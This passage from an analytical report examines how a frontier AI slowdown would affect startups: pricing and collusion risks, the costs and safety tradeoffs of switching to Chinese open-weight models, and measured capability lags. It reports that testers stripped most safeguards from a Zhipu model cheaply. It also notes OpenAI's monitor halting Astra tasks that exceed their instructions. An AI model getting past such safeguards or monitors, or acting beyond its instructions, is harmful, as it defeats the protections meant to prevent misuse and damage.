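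The threshold has to be updated regularly if it is to stay near the frontier. In the EU, the Commission can change it as technology develops. In the United States, Congress could update it slowly through legislation, or delegate the task to an agency that would depend heavily on the leading developers for technical advice. Those developers would have an interest in a threshold low enough to cover their closest challengers. The entrenchment argument is strongest here, because an exemption that protects small developers in the first version of a law may not protect them for long.

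### Whether startups would gain from a common slowdown

If every provider slows down equally, one advantage for startups that buy their models is that none falls behind because it chose the wrong provider, and none has to pay to switch. A startup that has just paid for a tested backup would gain less from it, since the backup's provider would be delayed too.

A law can also make release dates easier to predict if it sets fixed waiting periods and requires the start of each one to be published. Capability limits would not give startups a date. In the earlier example of a startup deciding whether to build a workaround, accurate notice of the next model was worth $100,000.

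The main cost to startups is probably weaker price competition. Ball points out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the first few months after release, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. If all the developers pause just after releasing new models, those models stay at the frontier longer, and their makers can keep prices high during that time without any agreement on price. Suppose a startup's agent processes 10,000 customs files a month at $2 each in model fees, and a rival developer's next model would have cut the fee to $1. A six-week delay to that model costs the startup about $14,000.

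Secret collusion could cost startups much more. People who meet regularly to discuss training schedules could easily start discussing discounts, and most of the recent downward pressure on the prices startups pay comes from competition between OpenAI and Anthropic. If a startup spends $1.2 million a year on models, a price rise of just over 8% for a year would cancel the $100,000 benefit of knowing the next release date.

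Startups therefore have more to fear from a private agreement between developers than from a public rule that slows development by the same amount. A regulator can set the limit and check compliance without the companies seeing each other's plans. Felstead, who wants some legal room for safety cooperation, says that any exemption should be narrow and come with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion. For startups, the most useful condition would bar developers from discussing prices, customers and individual release dates.

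## Switching to open-weight models, many of them Chinese

If a rule slowed every developer in the United States, startups could still use already published *open-weight models*, whose trained weights anyone can download and run without the developer's service. The most popular open-weight models are Chinese. If many startups moved to them during a slowdown, American developers would lose customers and more products would run on models with weaker safeguards.

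### What a startup gains and takes on

A provider can withdraw a closed model, change it or raise its price. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) points out that a startup with its own copy of an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely, even if the developer later changes the terms for newer versions. The June order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 could not have removed a model from a startup's own servers, though a government could still ban its use.

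In return, the startup has to run the model on its own or rented chips, or pay a hosting company to do so.

| | Closed model, through the provider's API | Open-weight model, through a host | Open-weight model, run by the startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cut off access | The provider | The host, but others can offer the same model | Nobody, short of a legal ban |
| What sets the price | The provider's price list | Competition between hosts | The cost of chips and engineers |
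| Who can change the model | The provider | The host | Only the startup |
| Who guards against misuse | Mostly the provider | Mostly the startup | The startup |
| Who trains the next version | The provider | The original developer | The original developer |

Startups that switch to open-weight models can easily underestimate the safety work. OpenAI's monitor stops an Astra task that seems to go beyond its instructions. A startup running an open-weight model has to build or buy a similar monitor, or go without one. But the startup also avoids having a monitor it doesn't control stop its agent partway through a harmless task.

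Running the model also has a fixed cost. Suppose a startup rents eight chips around the clock at $2 an hour each, or about $140,000 a year, and pays an engineer $200,000 a year to look after them. The startup saves money only if this setup replaces an API bill of more than about $28,000 a month and the eight chips can handle the work. Smaller startups will usually do better paying a host to run the model.

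These burdens seem to hold developers back more than model quality does. In a survey of about 1,400 developers in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the most common difficulties with open models were the cost of infrastructure (27%), security, privacy or compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%). Only 17% said that the models didn't perform well enough. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it had little reason to exaggerate these problems.

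### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest estimate of how far open-weight models lag closed ones, using an index from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the day when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368.

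Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks models can complete and found a lag of about 4.4 months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. When Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks, which the best closed models handled much better. A startup choosing a model for office work should therefore not rely on the 93-day figure.

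A startup also should not assume that the gap between open and closed models will soon disappear. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend line on another Artificial Analysis index until the gap reached zero. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka still measured a gap of three months.

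By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind 29 days later, because the weights hadn't changed. A startup that downloads a model no longer depends on a provider to keep it running, but still depends on somebody to train and publish a better one.

Meta is one candidate. In October it released Muse Wonder, which it sells, and three days later published the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that can run on two high-end desktop computers. According to Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, Meta called this the most capable American open-weight model to date. Amazon's Ergo had overtaken it by early December. Patience notes that Meta makes no money directly from either of its models, so startups can't be sure that it will keep giving them away.

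Startups can't count on Chinese releases either. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also cited reports that Beijing had considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models.

### What they cost

At the beginning of September, Mozilla found that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis's main index, at 60% of the price. But on 16 August, DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, raised its list prices for output to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level, which Mozilla called the first such increase for an open model.

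A cheaper model can cost a startup more overall if it makes even slightly more mistakes. The customs startup in the earlier example pays $2 in model fees per file and another $15 whenever its agent fails. Suppose it uses a closed model that gets 98% of steps right and so completes 67% of files. An open model at 60% of the price would save it 80 cents a file. But if the open model got only 97.6% of steps right, the agent would complete only 61% of files, and the extra failures would cancel out the saving. A startup that summarises sales calls would probably gain from the switch, because a slightly worse summary costs it almost nothing.

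Startups that stay with a closed provider can also benefit from open-weight models. Patience argues that these models limit what closed developers can charge, even if they don't win market share. A startup that has an open model tested and ready to use is in a better position to negotiate its next contract.

### What American companies use

The joint House report, published on 20 November, used three companies as examples. Only the third, Anysphere, resembles the startups discussed here.

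Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

DoorDash, the food delivery company, told investigators it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families, spending at least $5,000 on each. That threshold is low, so its total spending on them could have been as little as $125,000. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could move most other uses almost immediately.

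Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built its own model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. Building on an existing base model is an option between renting a finished model and training one from scratch. Because Anysphere can do this, a frontier developer would have less power to pressure it by withholding its best model.

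The committees found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as frontier models. Nobody has published a reliable count of how many startups do so. Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models, but a downloaded copy may never be used or may serve millions of people. *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, says the three most-used models on OpenRouter in October were Chinese. OpenRouter is a marketplace where customers can easily compare prices, so its users probably care more about price than most.

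### The case for limiting Chinese models

The committee chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compared these models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairs argued that AI models would be harder to remove, since anyone can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

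They also worried about how the models behave. The report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. It also describes how testers removed most of the safeguards from a model made by Zhipu, a Chinese company under US export restrictions, for an estimated $4,400. The share of harmful requests the model refused fell from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. This concern also applies to American open-weight models, since anyone could remove their safeguards the same way.

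The chairs made 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they want to bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and a national effort to build American open-weight models. Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering a milder rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models.

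None of this would stop a startup from using Qwen in a shopping app. But a startup that sold software to a defence contractor might have to replace its model, and large customers might demand the bill of materials before any law required it.

The three companies did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid Chinese developers nothing, and the committees accepted that user data is much less likely to reach China when the models run on American servers. Both points weaken the case against the companies. Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quoted Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in publishing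 this criticism, but the warning about costs is sound wherever a Chinese model is the cheapest one that does the job.

### If the frontier slows and the open models do not

Suppose open-weight models are six months behind the best closed ones. If a slowdown delays the best closed models by six weeks and open-weight developers keep their speed, the gap falls from 26 weeks to 20. With progress of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, the gap in scores shrinks from 7 points to 5.4.

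Raschka's method would take months to show the change, because it compares each open model with earlier closed models. If the frontier did not advance from the beginning of January until mid-February, an open model released in March would still match a closed model from the previous September. The measured lag would fall only around July, when open models passed the level at which the frontier had paused.

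The open models might slow down as well, which would preserve some or all of the gap.

| Time the open models lose when the frontier loses six weeks | Gap if it starts at 26 weeks | Gap if it starts at 93 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 weeks | 51 days |
| Three weeks | 23 weeks | 72 days |
| Six weeks | 26 weeks | 93 days |

Developers of open models would probably lose some time. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which one frontier developer makes an advance, and others work out how it was done, copy it and close the gap. By the paper's measurements, open models have caught up about twice as fast in each new era. But while a closed model is delayed, these followers have no new advance to copy from it.

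Followers also train their models on the output of closed models, a practice called distillation. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, The Decoder reported. In September, US security agencies assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run distillation campaigns on an industrial scale.

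But the followers' progress also depends on other things. Brookings attributes the Chinese developers' difficulties partly to a shortage of computing power caused by US export controls and limited capital, neither of which a pause in California would change. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that widespread use of Chinese models in factories and robots produces data that could improve the models in ways American developers can't easily match. That data would help most with industrial work and probably little with products such as legal software.

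How far followers catch up also depends on how long the slowdown lasts. A developer six months behind still has six months of other people's advances to absorb, and it can keep distilling the closed models already on sale. A six-week delay would probably narrow the gap at first, but the gap might partly reopen later as followers ran short of new advances to copy. A year-long slowdown would be a much better test of how far they can progress on their own.

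All this assumes that the whole closed frontier slips. If Anthropic is late and OpenAI isn't, open models still have OpenAI to catch.

### Whether a slowdown defeats itself

In September, Leavy (2026) argued in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Amodei's plan threatens both ways the United States could win the AI race. It could reach superintelligence first, or it could own the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, an area where China already leads.

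Applied to startups, the argument is that if American developers slow down for safety, startups will switch to Chinese open-weight models, which have weaker safeguards. The careful developers would then lose customers, and the public would be less safe.

The argument is weak in assuming that the slowdown would make startups switch. Suppose a startup needs an ability that closed models would reach in month 3 and open models in month 9. A six-week delay moves the first date to the middle of month 4, so the startup still buys the closed model. An open model would offer the ability first only if the slowdown lasted longer than the six-month gap. Kimi is only 93 days behind, however, so a slowdown of just over three months could be long enough for it to get there first, if Moonshot kept its speed.

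Startups that switch for price would do so without a slowdown. The House committees began their inquiry in April, and DeepSeek took first place on OpenRouter by number of requests on 3 August, according to Mozilla's figures, four days before OpenAI announced its concerns about Astra. A slowdown could still lead more startups to switch. In the example above, a startup willing to accept a model 6 points behind the frontier, but not 7, would switch. More would do so if closed developers cut their prices less often while new models were late.

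The startups' switching also probably would not cause most of the harm. A criminal can download Zhipu's model and strip its safeguards regardless of which model Airbnb uses for customer support. When an honest startup switches, the main added danger is that its own agent does damage that a closed provider's monitor would have caught. A startup that runs downloaded weights on American servers does not necessarily give the Chinese developer any money or data, although one that pays for the developer's own API does.

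A stronger version of the argument doesn't depend on startups. Closed models usually give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic began letting selected organisations use Mythos to harden their software in April, and the House committees wrote that by September Zhipu's model could build complete attacks at a comparable level. Defenders therefore had about five months. If Anthropic had given them access six weeks later and Zhipu's timing had stayed the same, they would have had about three and a half. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the danger depends on what Chinese systems can do as well as how far behind they are. On that view, slowing the leader doesn't reduce the danger from the follower's model unless the follower slows too.

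Amodei would combine pacing with measures that hold back the followers. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026) reports that he also wants action against industrial-scale distillation and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. But Washington can enforce tests on Meta and Amazon far more easily than on Moonshot. If the tests delayed only American open-weight models, startups that wanted to download a model would have more reason to choose a Chinese one.

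Chip controls could also extend the American lead enough for developers to slow down without losing much of it. Anthropic has argued that closing loopholes in the controls and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. A six-week delay would use up 45% of a 93-day lead but only about 8% of an 18-month one. But the longer lead is a hope for 2028, and export controls act slowly because Chinese developers keep the chips they already have.

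An international agreement would deal with the followers directly, but it is hard to seek one while tightening controls on the other side. Beijing called Amodei's September plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. A hotline is useful but falls far short of a limit on training.

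Lifland thinks an agreement with China is probably unavoidable, because he expects safety to require many years of slowdown and the American lead is much shorter than that. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, he thinks American developers should resume, but go as slowly as they can without losing.
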